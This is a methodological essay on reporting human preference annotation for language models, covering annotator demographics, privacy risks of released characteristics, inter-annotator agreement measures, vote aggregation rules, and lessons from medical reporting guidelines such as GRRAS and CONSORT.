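To compare groups, researchers can recruit equal numbers from each so that small groups are large enough to study. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) sought about 120 US raters, split equally among the 12 combinations of three age groups and four ethnic groups. Each rater judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The majority vote of such a pool, however, isn't the opinion of the US public.

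Excluding raters can change the demographics of the pool. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for low-quality work, such as suspiciously fast ratings. Judging by their counts before and after, they removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) point out in *Who and What?* that a pool of annotators can match the population while the few who label each item mostly don't. If a group makes up 10% of annotators and five people judge each item, 59% of items have no judge from that group.

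### Evidence that background matters

Background affected what PRISM participants talked about. Kirk and colleagues tested whether gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion predicted conversation topics, and 11% of the associations were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Older people, for example, talked more about elections and travel. Kirk and colleagues also surveyed participants' familiarity with language models (10% had none) but left it out of this analysis.

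Model rankings also varied by group. Among participants in Africa, mistral-7b ranked seven places higher than overall, and among those in Asia, llama-7b ranked seven places lower. Some of this variation is probably noise, since the order of the top ten models also varied widely between random samples of 100 people.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a sample of Americans choose one model for everybody. The population was generally less satisfied when 100 men chose than when 100 people from the representative sample did. When 100 white participants chose, average satisfaction was, if anything, higher, but non-white participants were worse off.

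In DICES, Google's in-house safety experts disagreed with the raters' majority verdict on 34% of conversations, and when they disagreed, the experts were usually stricter. These experts also define rating guidelines, so they may have applied a different standard rather than noticed more dangers. The evidence on ethnicity is mixed, since Latine raters agreed with one another most by one measure and white raters did by two others.

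In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 US crowdworkers pairs of often toxic comments that differed mainly in the group mentioned, such as Muslims in one and Lutherans in the other. They chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Each crowdworker judged 20 pairs, saying whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other, and then guessed how the average American would answer.

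The table gives each group's odds of accepting unequal treatment divided by the comparison group's odds. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Group and comparison | Own opinion | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|
| 38 and over, compared with under 38 | 0.85* | 1.27* |
| High school, compared with a bachelor's degree | 0.79* | 0.72* |
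| Independents, compared with Democrats | 0.81* | 0.68* |
| Republicans, compared with Democrats | 1.10 | 1.13* |
| LGBTQ+ people, compared with others | 0.94 | 1.25* |
| White people, compared with others | 0.94 | 0.91* |
| Men, compared with women | 1.01 | 0.97 |

These differences are modest. If 44% of younger people accept unequal treatment, an odds ratio of 0.85 implies that about 40% of older people do. Older people were less willing to accept unequal treatment themselves but more likely to think the average American would. (The paper's text reverses both effects, contradicting its own odds ratios.) LGBTQ+ annotators' own answers matched their predictions for the average American 73% of the time, compared with 90% for people over 67. Developers may therefore find different gaps between groups depending on whether they ask annotators for their own preferences or for what most people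 would prefer.

The significance tests probably overstate the evidence. Agis Lerner and colleagues used ordinary logistic regression, which treats about 20,000 answers as if each came from a different person. But 8.5% of annotators wanted equal treatment for every pair they saw, so one person's answers clearly resemble one another. If the correlation between them were 0.2, the true standard errors would be about 2.2 times as large (the square root of 1 + 19 × 0.2). The education gap would probably still be significant after that correction, but weaker differences might not be.

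The researchers also trained models on the guesses of different groups. Models trained on one group's guesses didn't generally predict that group's guesses best. For example, in predicting women's guesses, a model trained on men's guesses scored 62.7% and one trained on women's scored 62.0%.

### Evidence that background explains little

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help predict how a known individual will judge a new comment. Using 111,780 toxicity judgments by 5,002 people, they trained a model with a separate component for each person. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to random groups of the same sizes.

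The real groups were no better than the random ones. For women, the prediction score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with gender and 62.4 with random groups, and none of the differences in the study was significant. This means that once a model has a woman's own judgments, adding her gender doesn't measurably improve its predictions, though group averages may still differ.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing annotators' age, gender, race and education helps a language model predict their judgments, using five datasets, including DICES. This information made almost no difference for new annotators. It improved predictions slightly for people whose other judgments the model had seen in training, but an arbitrary identification number worked much better. However, all the annotators were in the US, and a model can't learn much about a group from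 a few people, however many judgments each one makes, and DICES has only 104 raters.

Maurer and colleagues reanalyzed four datasets of offensive or hateful language, accounting for some annotators being stricter than others. In the two datasets they analyzed in full, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself. One of these was POPQUORN, for which earlier researchers had reported demographic differences. Their method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed some real ones.

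Effects that depended on the content remained. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. Another apparent effect arose because Hindu annotators happened to receive more comments full of slang and misspellings. Before comparing groups, readers therefore need to know whether the developer assigned items at random.

Attitudes sometimes predict judgments better than demographics do. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) found no effect of gender after correcting for multiple tests, but did find a link between judgments and social attitudes. That link was inconsistent, since annotators with high scores on a short authoritarianism scale labeled significantly more items as sexist, but those with very high scores did not.

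The most recent evidence that answers are stable across demographic groups comes from advice rather than offensive language. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, had 550 people choose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten people judging each. Women chose the more empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%. The rate was 42% in both England and the US. The largest gap in empathy was by age, with 47% for people under 35 and 41–42% for older groups. Few raters came from other countries. The figures are also averages over many dilemmas, so opposite differences on individual dilemmas could cancel out.

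### How both findings can hold

Suppose two groups of equal size prefer answer A 65% and 55% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people within each group. Each group's average is 5 points from the overall average of 60%, so the variance between groups is 5², or 25. The variance within each group is 20², or 400. Group membership therefore accounts for 25/425, or about 6%, of the total variance between people.

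A study that compares averages would still detect the gap easily. With 500 people in each group, the 10-point difference is nearly eight times its standard error. But a study that predicts individual choices would find almost nothing, because the best guess is A for everyone, and that guess is right 60% of the time whether or not the researcher knows the person's group.

The gap can still matter to a developer, because a reward model trained only on the first group's preferences would learn a score difference of 0.62 between A and B, while one trained only on the second group's would learn 0.20. Disagreement between groups can also be concentrated in a few items. If two groups differ by 30 points on one item in ten and agree on the rest, the average gap is only 3 points.

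Individual annotators can differ greatly. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had chosen. Each annotator's overall generosity accounted for 29.1% of the variance, and their reactions to particular items for another 22.9%. Leaving out either of two annotators changed which model won. Anonymous identifiers made these differences visible, but with only three people, a demographic table could not have shown whether age, culture or personal taste caused them.

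### How characteristics identify people

Suppose a developer releases linked demographic data on 1,500 annotators from 20 countries, with five age bands, three genders and five ethnic groups. That makes 20 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 possible combinations, or one person per combination on average. If every combination were equally likely, about 37% of annotators, or roughly 550 people, would have a combination no one else had. In practice, the risk of being identified falls mostly on minorities, because they often have rare combinations that no other annotator shares.

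If an annotator's combination of demographic characteristics is unique in a dataset, a colleague or relative who knows that the person took part can often find their record and read every judgment they made about religion or abortion. A stranger couldn't identify the person from those characteristics alone, because thousands of people in a large country would share them. Even annotators who share their characteristics with others in the dataset aren't fully protected. If five annotators have the same characteristics and all gave the same answer, anyone who knows that one of them took part knows that person's answer.

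*Beyond Demographics* found that demographics improved a model's predictions mainly for annotators whose combination of four attributes nobody else shared, so the model was using the combination to identify individual annotators. This shows that unique combinations are common enough to affect research.

Deleting the demographic columns doesn't remove the risk either. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts and a short description of their values, and text like this can identify its author. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) proposes inferring an annotator's values from example ratings, so a long series of ratings could reveal views the annotator never stated.

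### Ways to reduce the risk

Coarser categories are the simplest remedy. The table shows their effect on the 1,500 annotators.

| Characteristics released for each person | Combinations | Average people per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 20 countries, 5 age bands, 3 genders, 5 ethnic groups | 1,500 | 1 |
| 4 regions, 5 age bands, 3 genders, 5 ethnic groups | 300 | 5 |
| 4 regions, 3 age bands, 3 genders | 36 | 42 |
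| 4 regions, 3 age bands | 12 | 125 |

The average size of demographic groups can hide much smaller ones. Agis Lerner and colleagues had only 12 non-binary participants, and splitting them by 4 regions and 3 age bands would create 12 cells averaging one person each. A developer therefore has to check the smallest cell and merge or withhold any cells below a minimum size. Merging protects people in small groups but makes their opinions harder to study.

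Pool-level tables protect people better because they don't connect anyone to a judgment, but readers can't use them to compare groups' choices. Publishing vote totals by group is a compromise, but it can still reveal individual votes. For example, if a developer reports that 12 non-binary annotators favored A by 8 to 4, then excludes one of them and reports 8 to 3, anyone who knows who was excluded can tell that this person chose B.

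A developer can restrict access by publishing the judgments under anonymous identifiers and giving the demographics only to researchers who sign an agreement. Researchers can still do most analyses, but independent checks are slower and the developer can refuse access to critics. Kirk and colleagues instead prohibited re-identification in PRISM's terms of use and acknowledged that privacy risks remain. Such a ban may deter researchers from re-identifying annotators, but it won't stop a hostile acquaintance from doing so.

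Making demographic questions optional respects annotators' choices but doesn't protect the privacy of those who answer. PRISM and DICES both let people decline each demographic question. DICES raters answered after finishing their work, so the questions couldn't influence their ratings. Their consent form let them ask Google to delete identifying data, but deletion doesn't remove copies that others have already downloaded. People who decline may differ from those who answer, so developers should report them as a separate category.

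For most datasets, the best combination is a pool-level table for everyone and restricted access to linked characteristics where group comparisons matter.

### When to ask for demographics

| Task | Demographics | Attributes closer to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, code or a company's house style | Leave out | Expertise and language |
| General helpfulness and tone | Country; others if the developer makes claims about a group | Language and experience with chatbots |
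| Offensiveness, safety, politics or culture | Pool-level table; linked if safe | Relevant attitudes, if safe to ask |
| Any task whose results are meant to speak for a public | Comparison with population figures | Whatever could plausibly change the vote |

Kunilovskaya and colleagues apply a similar rule when they score how completely papers describe annotation. They expect papers to report annotators' expertise, education and language proficiency for every task, but count five socio-demographic attributes only for tasks about subjective language and social meaning.

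Developers have good reasons not to ask annotators about their demographics more widely. A record of someone's sexual orientation can endanger them in a country that criminalizes gay relationships, whatever the developer promises. Members of small teams are also hard to protect, since colleagues could easily recognize one another in a detailed table of, for example, the 28 regular workers who answered Anthropic's survey. A table showing diverse annotators can also create false confidence, because people with the same demographics disagree so much.

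If developers don't ask annotators about their demographics, nobody can discover that a pool judging insults against a minority included no members of that minority. Developers can often check this by asking one voluntary question about membership in the relevant group and reporting only the total for the pool, without building a full profile of each person. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) already includes a field for annotator demographics, so developers can include the count in the dataset's documentation.

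### Proposed wording

1. State the countries your annotators lived in, their proficiency in the language of the answers and any expertise the task required.
2. If values or culture could affect the judgments, give a pool-level table of the characteristics most likely to matter and explain why you chose them. For other tasks, you may leave demographics out.
3. If you claim that the pool represents a population, name the population and describe how you drew the sample. Compare the two on the characteristics you matched and on important ones you didn't.
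4. Show how exclusions changed the pool, and give the number who declined each question.
5. If you compare groups, state how many people each contained and whether you assigned items at random. Use a method that allows for repeated judgments by the same person.
6. Before releasing linked characteristics, count the people in every combination and report your minimum cell size. Merge or withhold smaller cells, check free text for identifying details, and state who can have access.
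7. Make demographic questions voluntary, and do not guess the answers of people who decline. If collecting or releasing a characteristic would be unsafe, leave it out and say so.

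## Disagreement between annotators and how it is resolved

Two annotators of the same age, country and education can still choose different answers. One may have made a mistake, the question may have been unclear, the answers may have been about equally good, or the annotators may value different things. A developer should respond differently in each case, but an agreement rate doesn't show which case applies. The table gives four invented situations in which two annotators would agree on about 80% of comparisons.

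| Cause | How it produces 80% agreement | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Everyone prefers the same answers but clicks the wrong one 11% of the time | Outvote or correct the slips |
| Unclear question | On 40% of pairs, half the annotators read the guidelines in a way that favors A and half in a way that favors B | Rewrite the guidelines and ask again |
| Close answers | On 40% of pairs, the answers are so similar that people pick at random | Record a tie |
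| Different values or tastes | Two groups, with 72% and 28% of the annotators, prefer opposite answers on half of the pairs | Keep both views, or state whose view decides |

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. The votes on a single item rarely show whether annotators hold different valid views or one of them made a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines labels for hateful and offensive posts, points out that when three annotators split 2–1, the dissenting annotator may have a different threshold for what counts as hateful or offensive, or may have misread the post.

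Asking annotators to repeat a comparison helps to identify answers they consider nearly equal. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it "much better", and in 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Only ten people took part, but the gap suggests that many slight preferences are near-ties.

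Testing the guidelines before annotation starts can reduce misunderstandings. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) tested its guidelines on about 50 samples and revised them before five annotators judged each item. It concludes that unclear guidelines didn't cause the remaining disagreement, partly because all five annotators chose different labels for only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, because on a task with five labels, five annotators choosing at random would all choose different labels only 3.8% of the time.

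Reading the disputed answers can also suggest why annotators disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Diverging Preferences* for samples from two datasets, MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3. Annotators preferred opposite answers on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers attributed the disagreement at least partly to length in 38% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 44% of the disputed HelpSteer2 pairs, and to errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. About a fifth of the prompts were ambiguous. In one, the user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, and one answer described the server while the other acted like it. Most disagreements therefore don't look like mistakes. But the researchers inferred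 these causes from the text without asking the annotators, and they sometimes disagreed with each other about the causes.

### Three measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators chose the same option. With more than two annotators, researchers usually average it over all pairs of people. Some of this agreement would happen by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

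$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators used each label as often as they do overall but ignored the item being labeled. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at the level expected by chance.

Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of comparisons, and each picks the first answer half the time. By chance, they would both pick the first answer 25% of the time and both pick the second 25% of the time, so the expected chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.46. If each picks the first answer 80% of the time instead, $p_e$ is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.16. Someone who always clicked the first answer without reading would then agree with either annotator 80% of the time, more often than the annotators agree with each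 other.

For preference data, kappa depends on how the researcher codes the choices. Suppose the annotators pick a new model's answer over an old model's 80% of the time, and the software shows the new model's answer on a random side, so each annotator picks the left-hand answer about half the time. Kappa is 0.16 if the researcher codes the choices as "new" and "old", but 0.46 if the researcher codes the same choices as "left" and "right".

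*Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, the plan for a review of such studies in health and education, distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse: agreement, the degree to which ratings are identical, and reliability, the ability of a measurement to tell the rated things apart. Percent agreement measures agreement, while kappa is closer to a measure of reliability. If one of the two models being compared really is better on almost every prompt, careful annotators can agree often and still have a low kappa, because the correct answer hardly varies from prompt to prompt.

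Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected after shuffling all the judgments among the items. In the balanced example, alpha is 1 − 0.27/0.5, or 0.46, the same as kappa. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with items that some of them skipped, and it can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With squared distances, scores of −3 and −2 count as a disagreement of 1, while −3 and 3 count as 36. Weighted kappa does the same for two annotators.

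The choice of agreement measure can change which task seems to have gone better. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, an audit of how language-processing papers describe human evaluations, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first checked their own annotators against a consensus. Agreement was 81% on yes-or-no questions and 69% on multiple-choice questions, but the kappas were almost identical, at 0.51 and 0.52.

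### InstructGPT's agreement rates

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and that a separate, unscreened group agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. They called these rates quite high for such a complex task and noted that researchers on an earlier summarization project had agreed 73% of the time.

The two agreement rates correspond to kappas of 0.45 and 0.55 if annotators chose each option half the time, but 0.14 and 0.29 if they chose one option 80% of the time. To interpret the rates, readers therefore need to know how often annotators chose each option, along with several other facts.

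Agreement rates also depend on how ties are treated. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), human experts agreed 63% of the time when ties counted as a third option and 81% when ties were excluded. Judges choosing at random would agree 33% and 50% of the time, so the chance-corrected figures are about 0.45 and 0.62. The gap was even wider in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas. Two annotators gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time, but they preferred opposite ideas only 10% of the time.

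The order in which answers are shown also affects how often annotators agree. Suppose annotators pick the left-hand answer without reading in 20% of judgments, and two people who both read the answers agree 70% of the time. Two annotators then agree 64.8% of the time if they see the answers in the same order, and 60.8% if they see them in opposite orders. This four-point difference is almost as large as the gap between the two InstructGPT groups.

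The gap in agreement rates could also come from the prompts. OpenAI had most comparisons judged only once, so any agreement rate covers only the subset that several people judged. Suppose people agree on 90% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. The same people would then agree on 72.6% of pairs in a subset where 42% are easy, and on about 77% in one where 58% are easy.

The annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time. An annotator who misunderstands a prompt can get many of the pairs drawn from that ranking wrong, so a margin of error that treats every pair as independent is too narrow.

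### One set of votes, several labels

Aggregation means turning several annotators' judgments of one item into a single label or score. Suppose five annotators use the HelpSteer3 scale, on which negative scores favor answer A and positive scores favor answer B. Their scores are −1, −1, −1, 3 and 3, so three slightly prefer A and two strongly prefer B.

| Method | What the developer does | Training label |
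|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Counts three votes for A and two for B | A wins |
| Average | Adds the scores, divides by five and rounds 0.6 to 1 | B wins slightly |
| HelpSteer3 rule | Keeps the three closest scores and averages them | A wins slightly |
| Full agreement only | Drops any pair on which people prefer different answers | None |
| Adjudication | Asks a senior annotator, who finds an invented dosage in A | B wins |
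| Vote shares | Stores the proportion of votes for each answer | 60% A, 40% B |

A reward model trained on the vote shares would learn a score gap of 0.41 between A and B. Training it on the five votes as separate comparisons would produce the same gap. Training it only on the label "A wins" would push the gap higher.

Of the papers in Mei and colleagues' audit that described how they resolved disagreements, 38% used majority voting, 24% averaging and 17% a consensus process. Averaging takes account of how strongly annotators feel, but it gives one vote of 3 the same weight as three votes of 1, which is questionable if some annotators habitually use the ends of the scale.

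Vote shares need a rule for ties. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts each tie as half a vote for each side. If three of five annotators chose A, a sixth who saw no difference would lower A's share from 60% to 58%. Shares from a few people are also imprecise. Three annotators who each have a 70% chance of choosing A will be unanimous 37% of the time, and the developer would record that item as undisputed.

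#### Majority votes without a majority

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) shows how much a tie-breaking rule can matter in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. The two experts gave different labels for 50.1% of pairs, so the "majority of experts" depended on the tie-breaking rule about half the time. Depending on the rule, the experts and the crowdworkers favored opposite answers on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs.

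Jha avoided the problem by using only answer pairs on which each group was unanimous, and the groups favored opposite answers on 9.2% of those. Expertise may not explain all of these disagreements, because two groups of crowdworkers would also sometimes be unanimous in opposite directions. The study did not measure how often that happens, because it had no second group of crowdworkers.

Under four of the five rules, Jha got the same ranking of the six models from the experts' labels as from the crowdworkers' labels. But stable rankings don't show that the individual labels are stable. The rankings may also be less stable on longer lists, where models are closer together. Jha estimates that with ten models, switching from one group's labels to the other's would change at least one model's position 86% of the time.

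#### Adjudication

In adjudication, annotators discuss a disagreement or another person decides. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (Oster, Carney and colleagues, 2013) gives an unusually complete description of one such process. Three expert pathologists first classified each biopsy independently on a standard form, where they also recorded whether the case was borderline. When they disagreed, they received their original verdicts, re-examined the slide together at a microscope with several eyepieces, and continued a guided discussion until all three agreed.

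The final diagnoses are unanimous by design, so they don't show how often the experts agreed at first. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also let the most confident person prevail. Readers therefore need the agreement rate from before the discussion and the number of labels that changed. The method suits questions with a correct answer, such as whether a dosage is made up. If annotators disagree because some prefer long answers, an adjudicator only substitutes his or her own preference.

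#### Dropping disputed judgments

*HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after several quality measures. One was to keep only the three annotators who agreed most, out of up to five. In total, the vendor and researchers excluded about half of all annotations. Better work may explain part of the rise, but keeping the annotators who agree most also increases agreement by itself. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will always match, so keeping three that match produces perfect agreement.

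*Omni-Reward* reports an alpha of 0.701 right after describing the removal of samples on which annotators couldn't agree. The meaning of that figure depends heavily on whether the calculation included those samples. If it left them out, the alpha mostly reflects the filtering rather than the task and the annotators.

### What merging removes

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared individual annotators' labels with the majority label on eight tasks. For "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority, as did about a third of the 1,481 annotators who judged whether texts were positive or negative. In this sentiment dataset, white annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators had 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender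 and political affiliation were not significant.

The finding that a majority label misrepresents many individuals is better supported than the racial gap. The gap is small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.27), and the reported test implies about 2,390 scores, but there were only 1,481 annotators. The individual scores are also noisy because each person judged about 40 texts. Kappa can be low for a rare label such as disgust even when people agree on nearly every item.

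To benefit from keeping every annotator's vote, a developer also needs a training method that uses the disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained standard reward models on either majority labels or all the individual labels, then tested whether the models scored two responses closer together when annotators disagreed about them. Given one pair that annotators disagreed on and one they agreed on, the models identified the disputed pair 44–49% of the time, whichever labels they were trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. Models designed to predict the spread of opinions identified it 55–65% of the time, and all but one of these designs predicted individual preferences about as accurately as the standard models.

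*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models whose disagreements match those of the annotators. If 75% of people prefer A, models with 75% of the total weight should prefer A. A single model that always chooses A has a squared error of 0.25², or 0.0625, on this pair, while two models have none if the one that prefers A has a weight of 0.75 and the other has a weight of 0.25. On four datasets, two to four models together had a lower error than any single model that always picks one side. This comparison somewhat favors the multiple models, because a single Bradley-Terry model can also express a 75% probability. Unlike a single model, though, several models can represent separate, consistent viewpoints, and a developer could use each one to train a different version of the product.

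The rule for merging annotators' ratings can also change how a trained language model behaves. Ali and colleagues trained models to write less toxic answers, using the same toxicity ratings in five different ways.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First person's rating | 0.146 |
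| Only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed may have worked poorly mostly because it left too little data. Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, so this rule would leave roughly 260 of 1,761. But the amount of data doesn't explain everything, since averages worked almost as well as individual ratings despite providing only one label per answer. Averages preserve some information about strength that a majority vote discards.

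Merging can also make an acceptable answer look like a bad one. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority of the three people who judged them, so naming one winner would discard an answer that most of its judges accepted. The paper gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957 (Malaya's independence) or 1963 (the formation of Malaysia).

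Chua and colleagues connect this result to differences in culture and history. But participants accepted 65% of answers, and accepting that share at random would have given at least two answers a majority on about 80% of prompts. The 79% is good evidence that "rejected" doesn't mean unacceptable, but not that participants held distinct cultural viewpoints.

### Is it enough to release every judgment?

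A developer could argue that publishing every individual judgment makes a written account unnecessary, since readers can then resolve disagreements by whatever rule they like. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares publishing individual judgments to the way courts issue a binding majority ruling but also record dissenting opinions. Individual judgments are also useful for research. HelpSteer2's creators first published only average scores, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues needed the individual annotations for their study of disputed pairs, and later released them with the creators' support.

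Raw judgments alone don't show how the developer collected and filtered them. If the developer follows the HelpSteer3 rule and releases only the three scores it kept, the votes −1, −1, −1, 3 and 3 appear as three identical scores, and a reader would conclude that all the annotators slightly preferred A. Three matching votes may also come from independent judgments or from a long discussion. The file doesn't contain the instructions or any items the developer dropped, so a reader can't tell whether a dissenter broke a rule or gave the personal opinion the developer had asked for.

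Individual judgments also can't show how often annotators disagree if only one person judged each item. Jha could not use PRISM because no two participants had rated the same conversation. A developer can avoid this problem at modest cost by having two people judge each item in a random sample. With 500 such items and an agreement rate of 73%, the standard error of that rate is about two percentage points.

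Releasing individual judgments also puts annotators' privacy at risk. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of detail: the final label alone, the vote shares for each item, individual judgments under anonymous identifiers, and individual judgments with information about each annotator's background. Vote shares reveal less about individuals, but Halpern and colleagues note that readers can't tell from them which groups of annotators disagreed.

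Publishing individual judgments under anonymous identifiers is a good default for code or general helpfulness. For judgments about religion or politics, it may be safer to publish only vote counts and restrict access to the individual judgments. In both cases, a written account of how disagreements were resolved is necessary.

### Items from a medical guideline

Medical researchers have a 15-item guideline from 2011, known as GRRAS, for reporting studies of whether raters agree. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* recommends using it to plan a study as well as to report it. This advice also suits preference data, because researchers can't calculate agreement afterwards if no two people judged the same item.

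Several GRRAS items apply to preference data almost unchanged: the number of raters, rated items and repeated ratings, the sampling method, whether raters worked independently, and estimates of agreement with their statistical uncertainty. Oster and colleagues found the list very useful but recommended adding a description of how researchers reached the reference diagnosis. Preference datasets need the same addition, because the merged label often serves as the correct answer when others train or test a model. GRRAS has no specific items on ties, how options are coded or the rule for merging votes, so a standard for preference data has to add them.

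### Proposed wording

1. State how many people judged each item and how you chose the items that more than one person judged. If most items had a single annotator, have a random sample judged twice.
2. Say whether annotators judged independently. Describe any discussion and whether it took place before or after they recorded their choices.
3. Report percent agreement and a chance-corrected measure, both with margins of error and both from before you removed anything. Name the exact measure, and state how you coded the options, how often annotators chose each one and how you treated ties.
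4. Describe every step that turned individual judgments into training labels or results, including rounding and tie-breaking. Report your main result under at least one other reasonable rule.
5. If anyone adjudicated disagreements, state their role, what information they had and how many labels they changed.
6. Say what you think caused the disagreements and give your evidence, such as repeated questions or written reasons. Describe the kinds of items you dropped because people disagreed.
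7. Release individual judgments under anonymous identifiers, including the ones you didn't use, unless this would put annotators at risk. Otherwise, release the number of votes for each option on each item and explain what you withheld.

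## What a reporting guideline is, in medicine and in AI

The EQUATOR Network, an international group that promotes clear reporting of health research, runs a public register of more than 700 reporting guidelines. One of them is GRRAS, the 15-item list for studies of agreement between raters. Moher, Schulz and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines*, define a reporting guideline as "a checklist, flow diagram, or explicit text", developed with an explicit method, that guides authors in reporting a specific type of research. The EQUATOR Network's *What is a reporting guideline?* adds that the list is a minimum and must come with an account of how its makers arrived at it.

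This definition doesn't require the research to be good. Suppose a developer reports that it asked four friends to compare the answers, gave them no instructions, and dropped everyone who disagreed with the developer. The data are nearly worthless, but the reporting is excellent because readers can tell that they shouldn't rely on the data.

### Five ways to write about one decision

People often confuse reporting guidelines with other documents on the same topics. The table shows how each type of document might address the removal of annotators from a dataset.

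| Document | What it might say about removing annotators |
|---|---|
| Reporting guideline | State your removal rules, when you wrote them and how many people you removed |
| Rule of good conduct | Write your removal rules before you see the labels |
| Quality score | One point if the authors wrote the rules in advance |
| Documentation template | A box headed "Exclusions" for the dataset's creators to fill in |
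| Data-sharing rule | Release the removed judgments |

*Rules of good conduct* tell researchers what to do. *Ten simple rules for good research practice* (Schwab, Janiaud and colleagues, 2022) says researchers should justify their sample size, usually with a calculation. Under ARRIVE, the reporting guideline for animal research, authors should explain how they decided on the sample size and give the calculation if they did one. Researchers who stopped collecting data because they ran out of money, and who report this, satisfy the guideline but break the rule.

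A guideline can still improve conduct indirectly, because people who will have to disclose a weakness have a reason to avoid it. Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010), in *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, hoped for this effect in clinical trials but also warned that some authors might report what the checklist suggests instead of what they did. The same risk applies to preference data, because researchers asked whether they wrote their removal rules in advance can guess which answer looks better.

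Schulz and colleagues advise against using their checklist to produce *quality scores*, which is tempting because a checklist looks like a marking scheme. *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms* (Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues, 2020) explains why even measuring the completeness of reporting requires a separate form. Suppose a checklist has ten items, two don't apply to a paper, and the paper reports six of the other eight. Its completeness is 75%, but counting the two inapplicable items as missing gives 60%, and counting them as met gives 80%.

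Scorers also have to decide what counts as reporting an item. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues report hourly rates of $28 to $90, depending on education and country, while the HelpSteer3 paper describes one vendor's pay as "fair and competitive". A scorer who checks only whether a paper mentions pay would give both the same mark. To avoid this problem, TRIPOD's developers, who wrote the guideline for medical prediction models, published a second form that splits each item into yes-or-no questions with scoring instructions. Kunilovskaya and colleagues wrote similar rules for their audit of language-processing papers. They count annotation guidelines as released only if the paper points to a document, such as an appendix or a web page, and not if it only describes the task.

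*Data-sharing rules* apply to the data rather than the article. Under the FAIR principles, for example, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A developer can follow all of them and publish a well-organized file of chosen and rejected answers without reporting who made the choices.

Even the EQUATOR register mixed these categories. Schlussel, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting guidelines used varying methodology to develop recommendations*, examined the 405 records in the register in October 2018 and found that only 262 presented a reporting guideline. The rest included 29 papers on collecting, managing, analyzing or presenting data and 25 on how to conduct research.

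### How medical researchers made CONSORT

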